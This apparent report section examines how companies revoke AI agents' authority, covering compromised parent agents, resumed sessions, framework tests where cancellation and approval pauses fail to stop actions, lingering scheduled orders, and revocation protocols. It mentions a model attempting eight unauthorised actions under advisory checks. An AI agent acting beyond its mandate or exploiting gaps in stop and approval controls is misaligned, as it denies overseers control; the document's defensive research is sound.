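Sub-agent sessions may also keep running after the task they were started for has ended. A company can keep idle sessions in a pool to avoid setting up each sub-agent again. Sato requires a fresh mandate for every task and ends the pooled sessions when the coordinating agent's session ends, when they have been idle too long, or when they have used up their allowance of resources. A sub-agent waiting in the pool is therefore running without authority for a task, unlike an orphan that still has a valid mandate. The software still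 has to make sure the sub-agent doesn't keep an old token.

A cascade works only if the tree is complete. With the offline tokens in Niyikiza's draft, the main agent can create a child without notifying the company's server, so the server has no entry to revoke. The vendor would instead have to check the status of every token in A's chain. Dana's company could avoid this by accepting only mandates that the central component has checked and recorded. But its agents would then depend on that component to start sub-agents, as they depend on the server in Token Exchange.

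### When an attacker controls the parent agent

At 10:00 an attacker takes control of the main agent. At 10:05 the main agent gives sub-agent A a token to order eight laptops from vendor 1 before noon, and tells it to choose an overpriced model. The company discovers the problem at 10:20, kills the main agent and revokes its token. If the server that issued A's token doesn't link it to the main agent's, A's token still works, because its signature is genuine, it hasn't expired and the order is within its limits. Nobody has tampered with A either, but it is carrying out the attacker's choice of laptop.

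The vendor checks the credential it receives and its key, but not the condition of the agent that requested the credential. Tighter limits on A's token would reduce the loss but wouldn't show who had chosen the laptops.

Sato treats a suspected compromise as a separate reason for revocation. The component then stops the agent without waiting for a breakpoint, revokes every descendant and retires the temporary identities it gave to sub-agents. Work can resume only after a person approves a new mandate, and nobody may reuse the old credential or another derived from the same key.

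This also stops B, even if B got its instructions at 9:30, before the attack. The alternative is to work out which sub-agents received instructions after 10:00, but that requires accurate logs, and A could place its order in the meantime. Suspending both sub-agents while somebody reads the logs would be a reasonable compromise for a laptop order, but harder to justify for an agent that has to keep a service running.

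An attacker could also exploit the cascade by faking a report of a compromise, which would shut down the whole tree with no automatic recovery. Sato requires the component to verify automated reports against the signers' keys. It can't verify a human operator's report this way, and he suggests investigating repeated operator reports about the same agent.

Revocation doesn't reverse any purchases A made between 10:05 and 10:20. The company has to find those orders and cancel them with the vendor, if the vendor allows it.

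### When a saved session resumes

A stopped session can start again. McGuinness gives the example of a coding agent with approval to add passkey login to a product before a release freeze. The agent works for an hour, starts a sub-agent to repair tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes. A reviewer then finds a risky database migration in the work and freezes the branch, and the company revokes the approval in its governance system. But the revocation doesn't reach the software that runs the agent. The next morning that software reloads the saved session, the sub-agent finishes retrying the tests, and the agent updates the pull request.

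The session resumed as intended, but the saved state held no current record of whether anybody still wanted the work.

The agent could still update the pull request if its cached access token had not expired, or if it used a credential with no link to the mandate, such as a developer's long-lived key. If it had needed a new access token, and the authorization server had checked the mandate first, the server would have refused to issue one.

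To keep a saved session from resuming under a revoked mandate, the software can store the mandate's identifier with the session and check the mandate's status when the session resumes, before refreshing a token or taking the next step. If the company has revoked the mandate, the software drops the queued work and stops the sub-agents. It can keep the saved files so that a developer can recover useful code. This adds one lookup to every restart, and an agent has to wait if the mandate service is down. The sub-agent needs the same check because its retry loop may resume on its own. This check won't catch a mandate that the company revokes after the agent has resumed, so the code repository must still be able to refuse the update.

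If the company wants a revoked session to continue, Sato requires a new mandate that names the old one, gives the reason for the revocation and allows nothing beyond the original scope. A human principal must approve the new mandate if the session was revoked after a suspected compromise or an attempt to exceed the agent's scope. After planned maintenance, a missed signal or an operator's override, the operator can issue the mandate alone and has five minutes by default to notify the principal. An agent could therefore work for almost five minutes on a purchase that Dana no longer wants before she learns that it has restarted. Asking her first would prevent that but would leave the agent idle whenever she was in a meeting.

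### Testing the stop commands in six frameworks

Even if the company sends the right command, the agent's software may carry it out only in part. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI.

The main tests didn't use a language model, since a model's choices would only have added randomness. Each test was a short program in which one action wrote a line to a log at the point where a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. From the log, Khan could see whether the action took effect before or after the stop. He decided in advance what would count as a failure, and each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

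| Command | What a user is likely to expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Nothing takes effect once the program reports the cancellation | An action could take effect afterwards in all six frameworks |
| Time limit | Nothing takes effect once the program reports a timeout | An action took effect afterwards in three; a fourth reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect |
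| Pause for approval | Nothing takes effect until a person decides | Another action went ahead during the pause in all five frameworks that have one |
| Resume after approval | Finished actions don't happen again | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action; three other frameworks didn't |

The cancellation failures come from the way programs run slow tools. In Python, a framework often runs such a tool on a separate thread, and Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. Cancelling the run stops the code that was waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running and places the order. When Khan wrote the same tool in a style that Python can interrupt while it waits, cancellation worked in all three frameworks where he tested it. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the action took effect even with that style. Whether the cancel button works can therefore depend on how someone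 wrote the tool, which Dana can't see.

The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. Two avoided the problem, and OpenAI's kit did so partly by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. The developer finds this out when building the agent and has to rewrite the tool or do without the time limit. That is inconvenient, but better than a time limit that doesn't stop the tool.

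The approval pause fails when an agent does two things in the same step. Say Dana's agent asks her to approve a laptop order and at the same time emails 16 new employees a delivery date. The framework holds the order, but the email goes out. If Dana rejects the order, the employees will be expecting laptops that aren't coming.

She couldn't prevent this by answering faster. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, and all 577 actions that were parallel to the pause in the same step took effect before anyone could have answered. None of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. CrewAI has no comparable pause to test, because it asks a person for feedback after the tool has run.

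How often this happens depends on whether a model proposes such actions together. Khan ran four live models on three tasks he chose because they tended to trigger the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which he hadn't written, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o still grouped two or more account changes in 9 of the 52 batches that included any.

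Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in the issue trackers of three projects. Some described repeated actions or runs that wouldn't stop, but none described an action that went ahead while a person was deciding. People may not notice when that happens, or it may be rare. The tests show that the frameworks allow it, but they don't measure how often it harms anyone.

### Broken promises and mistaken assumptions

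Khan describes these results as a mismatch between what the commands do and what their names and documentation lead users to assume, not as bugs. The distinction affects who has to act, since a maintainer can be expected to fix software that breaks a written rule, while a user who has misread the rule needs a different tool or an extra safeguard.

LangGraph's documentation states that a resumed step starts again from the beginning. If a step places an order before pausing, it will place a second order when it resumes. To avoid a duplicate order, the developer can move the order to after the pause or give it an identifier that lets the vendor reject a repeat.

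Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, a system that companies use for long-running workflows. A tool in Temporal receives a cancellation only if it regularly sends a signal that it is still running. Khan's test tool sent no such signal and took effect after the cancellation, as the documentation implies. MCP's documentation is equally clear about the limits of its task cancellation. In these cases the software works as documented, and an operator who needs cancellation to reliably stop a tool has to add that safeguard.

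The approval pause is a less clear case. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which most readers would take to mean the whole workflow. Khan found no warning in any of the frameworks' documentation that parallel actions continue during a pause. One of LangGraph's maintainers had opened an issue about how it handles several pauses at once, which suggests that people on the project also thought something was missing. Still, the documentation doesn't guarantee that nothing else will happen during a pause. This is closer to a broken promise than the repeated actions are, but Khan leaves that judgment to the maintainers.

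Breaches are easier to identify when the rule is exact. For example, a system that claims to follow Sato's draft has broken the rule if it leaves A's mandate off the revoked list after a full cascade.

The simple rule that a termination command stops the session it names doesn't settle the cancelled-thread cases, because "session" is ambiguous. If it means the loop that calls the model, a framework can stop the loop and correctly report success while a remaining thread places an order, but that report is false if "session" includes every thread and program the loop started. Anyone who writes this rule for a product has to specify which meaning applies. The broader meaning matches what users expect, but it requires the framework to track everything it starts and wait until all of it has ended before reporting success.

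### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's remedy leaves the frameworks as they are and adds a separate program, SoundGate, which controls whether an action may take effect. Just before a tool sends an email or places an order, it gives the gate an identifier for the run, a key for the action and a note of whether a person must approve it. The gate applies these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
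2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

A thread that survives a cancellation can keep calculating, but the first check stops its order. During an approval pause, the agent can keep reading catalogues and comparing prices. The email to the new employees would wait only if the developer had also marked it as needing approval.

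With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause. The gate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. To see whether it interfered with legitimate work, he ran 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes the agent attempted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. A person would take far longer to decide, but that delay would come from the approval requirement rather than the gate. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

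These results depend on every action passing through the gate. The Python code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines long, but a developer has to find every tool that can change something and route it through that code. If the developer misses one, its actions go ahead unchecked.

Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the tools from connecting to anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody will notice. Writing to shared files and passing messages to other programs on the machine need separate restrictions, and he built all of these for Linux only.

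The key must also stay the same when a framework repeats an action. If a tool generates a new key each time, the gate treats the repeat as a separate order and releases both. If two different orders share a key, the gate blocks the second, which is safer but could leave the company short of laptops. Khan's computer-checked proofs cover a model of the gate's decisions. He compared the model with the program over 12 million random operations and found no differences, though this is weaker evidence than a proof about the program itself.

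When the gate is down, tools must treat every action as refused. Dana's agent would stop buying during an outage, which is inconvenient but prevents it from bypassing the gate after a crash.

The gate can't recall an action after releasing it, so the vendor still needs its own check just before it commits an order. The gate's check is also needed because, if the mandate is still valid, the vendor can't tell that an order comes from a thread left running after the session ended.

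SoundGate also has to receive the cancellation. If Dana revokes her mandate on the authorization server and nothing forwards the revocation to the gate, the gate continues to release orders for a run it still treats as active. Cancelling the main agent's run also doesn't cancel the runs of sub-agents that have their own run identifiers. To stop A and B, the company has to send the gate a cancellation for each of their runs, so it needs to know which runs the purchase started.

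## How to establish that no authority is left

At 10:30 the purchasing agent opens a customer account with vendor 2 to get a business discount, and sets its order for two laptops to repeat every month. The vendor checks the mandate once, correctly, when the agent sets up the repeat order. At noon Dana's company stops the agent and both sub-agents, and revokes her mandate and everything derived from it. On the first of next month the vendor's scheduling program places the order again, and the company owes another $2,800, even though no agent is running and no program presents a token.

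### What can hold authority after the agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang, who designed the shared budget with reservations, use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use authority, including things that wait for months without running. Their *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* lists credentials, queue entries, timers and reservations among others. Dana's agent could have left these:

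| Carrier | Example | Why it may survive the revocation | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | A token that sub-agent A obtained from vendor 1's own server | The company's server has no record of it | Ask vendor 1 to revoke it |
| New account | The account with vendor 2 | It has its own password | Close it or take it over |
| Scheduled job | The monthly reorder | The vendor doesn't check the mandate again | Delete the schedule |
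| Queued message | An order waiting for vendor 1's order program | The program may trust anything already in the queue | Refuse it when it leaves the queue |
| Reservation | Eight laptops that vendor 3 is holding | Confirming the purchase may take only a booking number | Release it |
| Prepared order | A draft that the company's purchasing system will submit at 18:00 | That system uses its own credentials | Delete the draft |

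Removing a carrier is usually easier than finding it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state for long periods, found that researchers usually treat credentials as configuration settings. Almost none of the work it covers addresses retiring a token when its authority lapses or recording which credential permitted which action. Without such records, someone at Dana's company would have to search three vendors' websites by hand.

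Restoring a saved session can also bring back authority the agent has already used. After a restart, the model may word a request slightly differently, so the vendor treats it as a new order. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may react to a timeout by splitting an order or switching tools, which defeats duplicate checks that rely on a fixed identifier. The agent's software can prevent some repeats by saving the result of each completed call and returning it after a restart instead of calling the vendor again.

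The company could also forbid agents from opening accounts or scheduling repeat orders. It would then lose the discount unless a person opened the account. A milder rule would require the agent to label every account and schedule with the mandate's identifier, so that an administrator could search for them later. That works only if the vendor's forms have a field for the label.

### What revocation can't undo

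Once vendor 1 has delivered eight laptops, the company has to pay for them whatever happens to the mandate. The company also cannot recall the new employees' home addresses once the agent has sent them to a vendor. Revoking access to the staff directory blocks further reads, but Zhou and Zhang point out that copies the agent has stored need separate controls. The company can ask the vendor to delete the addresses, but it would be hard to check that the vendor did so.

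Returning the laptops would offset the purchase, but a return is a new action and needs its own authority. A complete revocation at noon therefore also ends the agent's right to send anything back. Dana would have to arrange the return herself or sign a narrow mandate for it.

If a vendor's reply never arrives, revoking the agent's authority prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the original order went through. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the request and the approval behind it until the vendor confirms what happened. A vendor that recognises duplicates may still not report whether it completed the first attempt.

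The company can therefore limit its aim to ensuring that nothing new can happen under the old mandate and that everything already done under it is on record.

### When every counter reads zero

An administrator might check for leftover work by looking at queue counters and permission lists. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested such signs on widely used server software. In each test he withdrew the authority or cleared the queue, waited for the usual sign of success, and then let work proceed under the old authority.

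| Software | Sign of success | What the old work did | With an added control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS, a messaging system | Counters showed no stored or pending messages | Published a message in 30 of 30 runs | 0 of 30, after waiting for programs to finish messages they had received |
| Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines | The server refused a new request from the same user | Saved its change in 30 of 30 runs | 0 of 30, with a second permission check |
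| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Kafka reported that it had deleted the permission | Wrote its message in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10, after waiting for every server to apply the deletion and for earlier requests to finish |

All three products behaved as documented. The NATS counters, for example, cover only messages inside NATS, and a program had already taken this one out and was still working on it.

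In the Kafka runs, a server that hadn't yet applied the withdrawal let the request through. Once every server had applied it, none would authorise new requests. But when Santos-Grueiro paused a request that had already passed the check and released it after that point, it still wrote its message. His first model ended when every server had applied the withdrawal, which had seemed to be enough, so even a sound proof about that model would have missed the problem.

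His remedy, Effect Fence, records the current version of the permission when a request passes the check and tracks the request until it has written its message. Withdrawing the permission closes that version. Effect Fence reports success only when every server has applied the withdrawal and no request from the closed version remains. Other users' requests can continue in the meantime, because the programs don't all have to be idle. In the test deployment, the full set of controls reduced throughput by 15% to 19%, though he didn't control what else the machines were doing. The guarantee covers one user, one message stream and a fixed set of servers.

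### Retiring a grant across several services

Dana's purchase involves her company's server, three vendors and the queues between them, so a fence at one service isn't enough. Zhu and Wang describe a protocol that combines evidence from all of them. If every service supported it, the noon cancellation would go like this:

1. At 12:00:00 the company's server marks version 1 of Dana's grant as retired. In the same transaction it saves a list of every service and message channel that the grant could reach, and a list of the messages already sent under it.
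2. The server stops issuing anything under version 1, including tokens, sub-agent mandates and extensions. Agents that already hold authority under version 1 can still use it for the moment.
3. The server identifies the unfinished work that relies on version 1. This requires every task, credential and scheduled job to have a record of the grant behind it.
4. Each vendor receives the notice and begins to refuse version 1. Vendor 1 does so at 12:00:04 and records that point in its log. It had accepted an order for four laptops at 12:00:02, so it signs a receipt for that order. It refuses another order at 12:00:05.
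5. The services give every message on the saved list exactly one final outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
6. Each service signs a report on its part of the work, including receipts, unfinished tasks and anything it couldn't determine. A checker combines the reports and issues a certificate only if they account for everything.

Vendor 1 can determine what happened in the three seconds around noon without synchronised clocks, by comparing the order's place in its own log with the point where it began refusing version 1. The order at 12:00:02 came first, so the company still owes $5,600 for it despite the certificate. The certificate establishes that no listed service will accept another order under version 1 and that every order accepted during the changeover has a receipt.

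AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already offers a simple cut-off of this kind. An administrator can set a rule that denies every request signed with temporary credentials created before a chosen time. The rule works even if nobody has a list of those credentials. But it doesn't affect long-term credentials, so a permanent key an agent had obtained would still work.

### A message between two empty queues

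The fifth step deals with a message that neither its sender nor its receiver currently holds. Suppose the company's queue sent A's order to vendor 1 at 11:59:59, and the message took three seconds to arrive:

- At 12:00:00 the company's queue is empty, and it reports this truthfully.
- At 12:00:01 vendor 1 has no order from A, and it also reports this truthfully.
- At 12:00:02 the order arrives and vendor 1 accepts it.

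Anyone who combined the two reports would have concluded, wrongly, that no work was left. Zhu and Wang therefore require three sets of message identifiers to match:

sent before retirement = on the saved list = given a final outcome.

At 12:00:01 A's order is on the saved list but has no final outcome, so the checker detects that work remains. It compares identifiers rather than totals because the totals would still agree if one message went missing and the receiver recorded another twice.

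The method comes from older research on detecting when a computation spread over many machines has finished. The older methods check for idle programs and empty channels, but the monthly reorder can wait on vendor 2's server while every program is idle. Zhu and Wang therefore track carriers as well as running programs. A single lost message can still delay the certificate indefinitely, unless the message has an expiry time that the receiver enforces.

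### A worker with two grants

Suppose the company also has a delivery agent that books slots. Dana's purchasing agent uses it for laptops, and the facilities department's agent uses it for desks. If the company revokes everything below Dana's mandate in the delegation tree, it also removes the delivery agent, and no slots get booked for the desks.

Keeping the delivery agent is also risky, because it may still have a task to book the cancelled laptops and could present its grant from facilities when it makes the booking. It would then be using another department's authority to carry out a task that Dana no longer has the authority to assign.

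Zhu and Wang avoid both outcomes by deciding separately about each task. Each task has a record of the grant it is using and any others that would be sufficient. A task can switch to another grant only after a fresh authorization decision, and the new grant must cover the same operation without widening its effects. The desk deliveries never relied on Dana's grant, so they continue. The laptop delivery can't switch, because the facilities grant covers only desks. If a delivery needed both Dana's grant and building security's approval, losing either would end it.

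Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for which agents should lose authority. They treat each grant as an arrow from one agent to another. Let *G* be the whole set of arrows and reach(*G*) the agents that somebody can reach by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as Dana or the head of facilities. If a company withdraws grant *e*, the agents that lose authority are

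reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

These are the agents for which every path included *e*. The delivery agent still has a path from facilities, so it keeps its authority. Databases have handled this case for years. When an administrator revokes a privilege with a cascade in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a user who also received that privilege through someone else may keep it.

To compare this rule with simpler ones, Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 cases they withdrew one grant from an agent that also had another. Their rule preserved the agent every time, while a cascade down the tree removed it every time. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation, a cascade limited to one organisation's records failed to remove agents that should have been removed. The 500 runs were 20 repetitions of each of 25 combinations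 of workflow and input, all prepared for the study, so they don't show how often companies share agents this way.

When the company withdraws several grants at once, it has to work out their combined effect. Suppose it cancels the laptops and the desks together. A program that checks each withdrawal separately keeps the delivery agent both times, because the other grant still supports that agent. The program should remove both arrows before working out which agents are still reachable. In about 21% of cases on randomly generated networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that had no authority left.

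A vendor can verify the result without contacting the company's server, but only if each agent's owner signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted. Otherwise, someone could hide a surviving grant and make a working agent appear cut off. Verification took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. The vendor does it once, when news of a revocation arrives, so it doesn't delay individual orders.

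VERA's rule assumes that any one grant is enough, and it doesn't cover how vendors learn of the withdrawal. It also determines only which agents keep their authority, so the delivery agent can pass VERA's test and still have the laptop booking in its task list.

### What the company has to remember

A list of who currently has access is not enough to apply such a rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export. The agent may have permission only through a manager agent, or the organisation may also have granted it permission directly. The list of current permissions is the same in both cases, but if the organisation revokes the manager agent's grant, the export should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

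Choi and colleagues calculate how much such a list can leave out. For *N* agents and one permission, at least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different sets of grants can give every agent the same current access and still require different decisions later. With ten agents, that amounts to 45 yes-or-no facts missing from the list. Storing 45 bits is trivial. The danger is that someone tidies up the records and deletes a grant that looks redundant, or that a program replaces the history with a summary. A company could shorten the record by allowing each agent only one source for each permission, but the delivery agent would then be unable to hold the same permission independently from two departments.

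Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could keep track of grants. They wrote pairs of cases with opposite correct answers and counted a pair only when the model got both right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from a short summary. Both cases in a pair had the same summary, so the model failed because it lacked information rather than because it reasoned poorly. In another test, models took their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs from its notes and Gemma 4 solved 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record of the grants.

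A trusted program outside the model should therefore hold the full record and enforce the decision. In separate runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions when the check only gave advice and eight when a program enforced it. All eight took effect in the advisory runs, and none did in the enforced runs.

### Three possible verdicts

After combining the reports, Zhu and Wang's checker gives one of three verdicts:

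- "Quiescent" means that the listed services have accounted for all the old work and will refuse anything new under the retired grant.
- "Not quiescent" means that the checker has found something left, such as an open task or a message without a final outcome.
- "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

If the checker finds an open task at vendor 1 and gets no report from vendor 2, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the open task proves that work remains. Waiting never turns either negative verdict into "quiescent", because a vendor that doesn't answer for a week has given the company no new evidence.

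For some services, "indeterminate" is the only answer a checker can justify. Suppose vendor 3 can't list its scheduled orders, refuse the old grant or confirm that an order has ended. Dana's company would then observe the same things today whether vendor 3 had no order scheduled for it or had one for next month. A checker that answered "quiescent" would be wrong if the order existed, and one that answered "not quiescent" would have no evidence of leftover work. More computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information is on vendor 3's server.

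One such vendor prevents a certificate for the whole purchase, even if the other two supply perfect reports. Santos-Grueiro's analysis likewise gives no verdict when evidence is insufficient, which happened on seven of the eight operations he examined. He chose the eight to test this safeguard, however, not to estimate how common the problem is.

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases, and all 17 matched the outcomes they had registered. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

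| What the controller did | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Retired the grant, but the service didn't refuse it | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Retired the grant, and the service refused it | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart or with a program that had loaded old data | Refused in 2 of 2 |

Retiring the grant prevented new authority from being created, but an action already on its way was stopped only because the service refused it.

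Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records of each run. Its results matched all 17 outcomes. They then altered the records in 44 ways, such as moving a message to after the retirement, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the files looked intact. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

The tests involved no outside providers, network requests, payments or real orders, and cases named after services such as MCP tasks only imitated those services. The results support the protocol's logic in the chosen cases, but they don't show that any vendor can produce the required reports or how much the protocol would slow a real system.

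### Services missing from the list

Zhu and Wang prove that the checker never issues a false certificate if several assumptions hold. One is that the list saved in the first step covers every route by which the old grant could have an effect.

Suppose the company lists vendor 2's ordering service but overlooks the vendor's scheduling program. Every service on the list reports accurately, every message has an outcome, and the checker issues a certificate. Two laptops still arrive next month. The checker followed its rule, but it can't detect a route missing from the list. Santos-Grueiro's first Kafka model had the same weakness because it left out the last part of a request's path.

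The company would be more likely to get a complete list if it built the list while the agent was working. A proxy between the agent and the vendors could list each request to open an account or schedule an order before forwarding it. This would slow the agent slightly, and the proxy would have to recognise such requests on every vendor's site. The list would still omit any schedule that the agent had arranged by email.

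A limit on payment can catch some of what the list misses. The company could give the agent a payment card that stops working when the mandate ends, so vendor 2 could not charge for the reorder. But the vendor might still send the laptops and invoice the company. If the vendor charges only on dispatch, closing the card at noon could also block payment for laptops the agent had properly ordered at 11:00.
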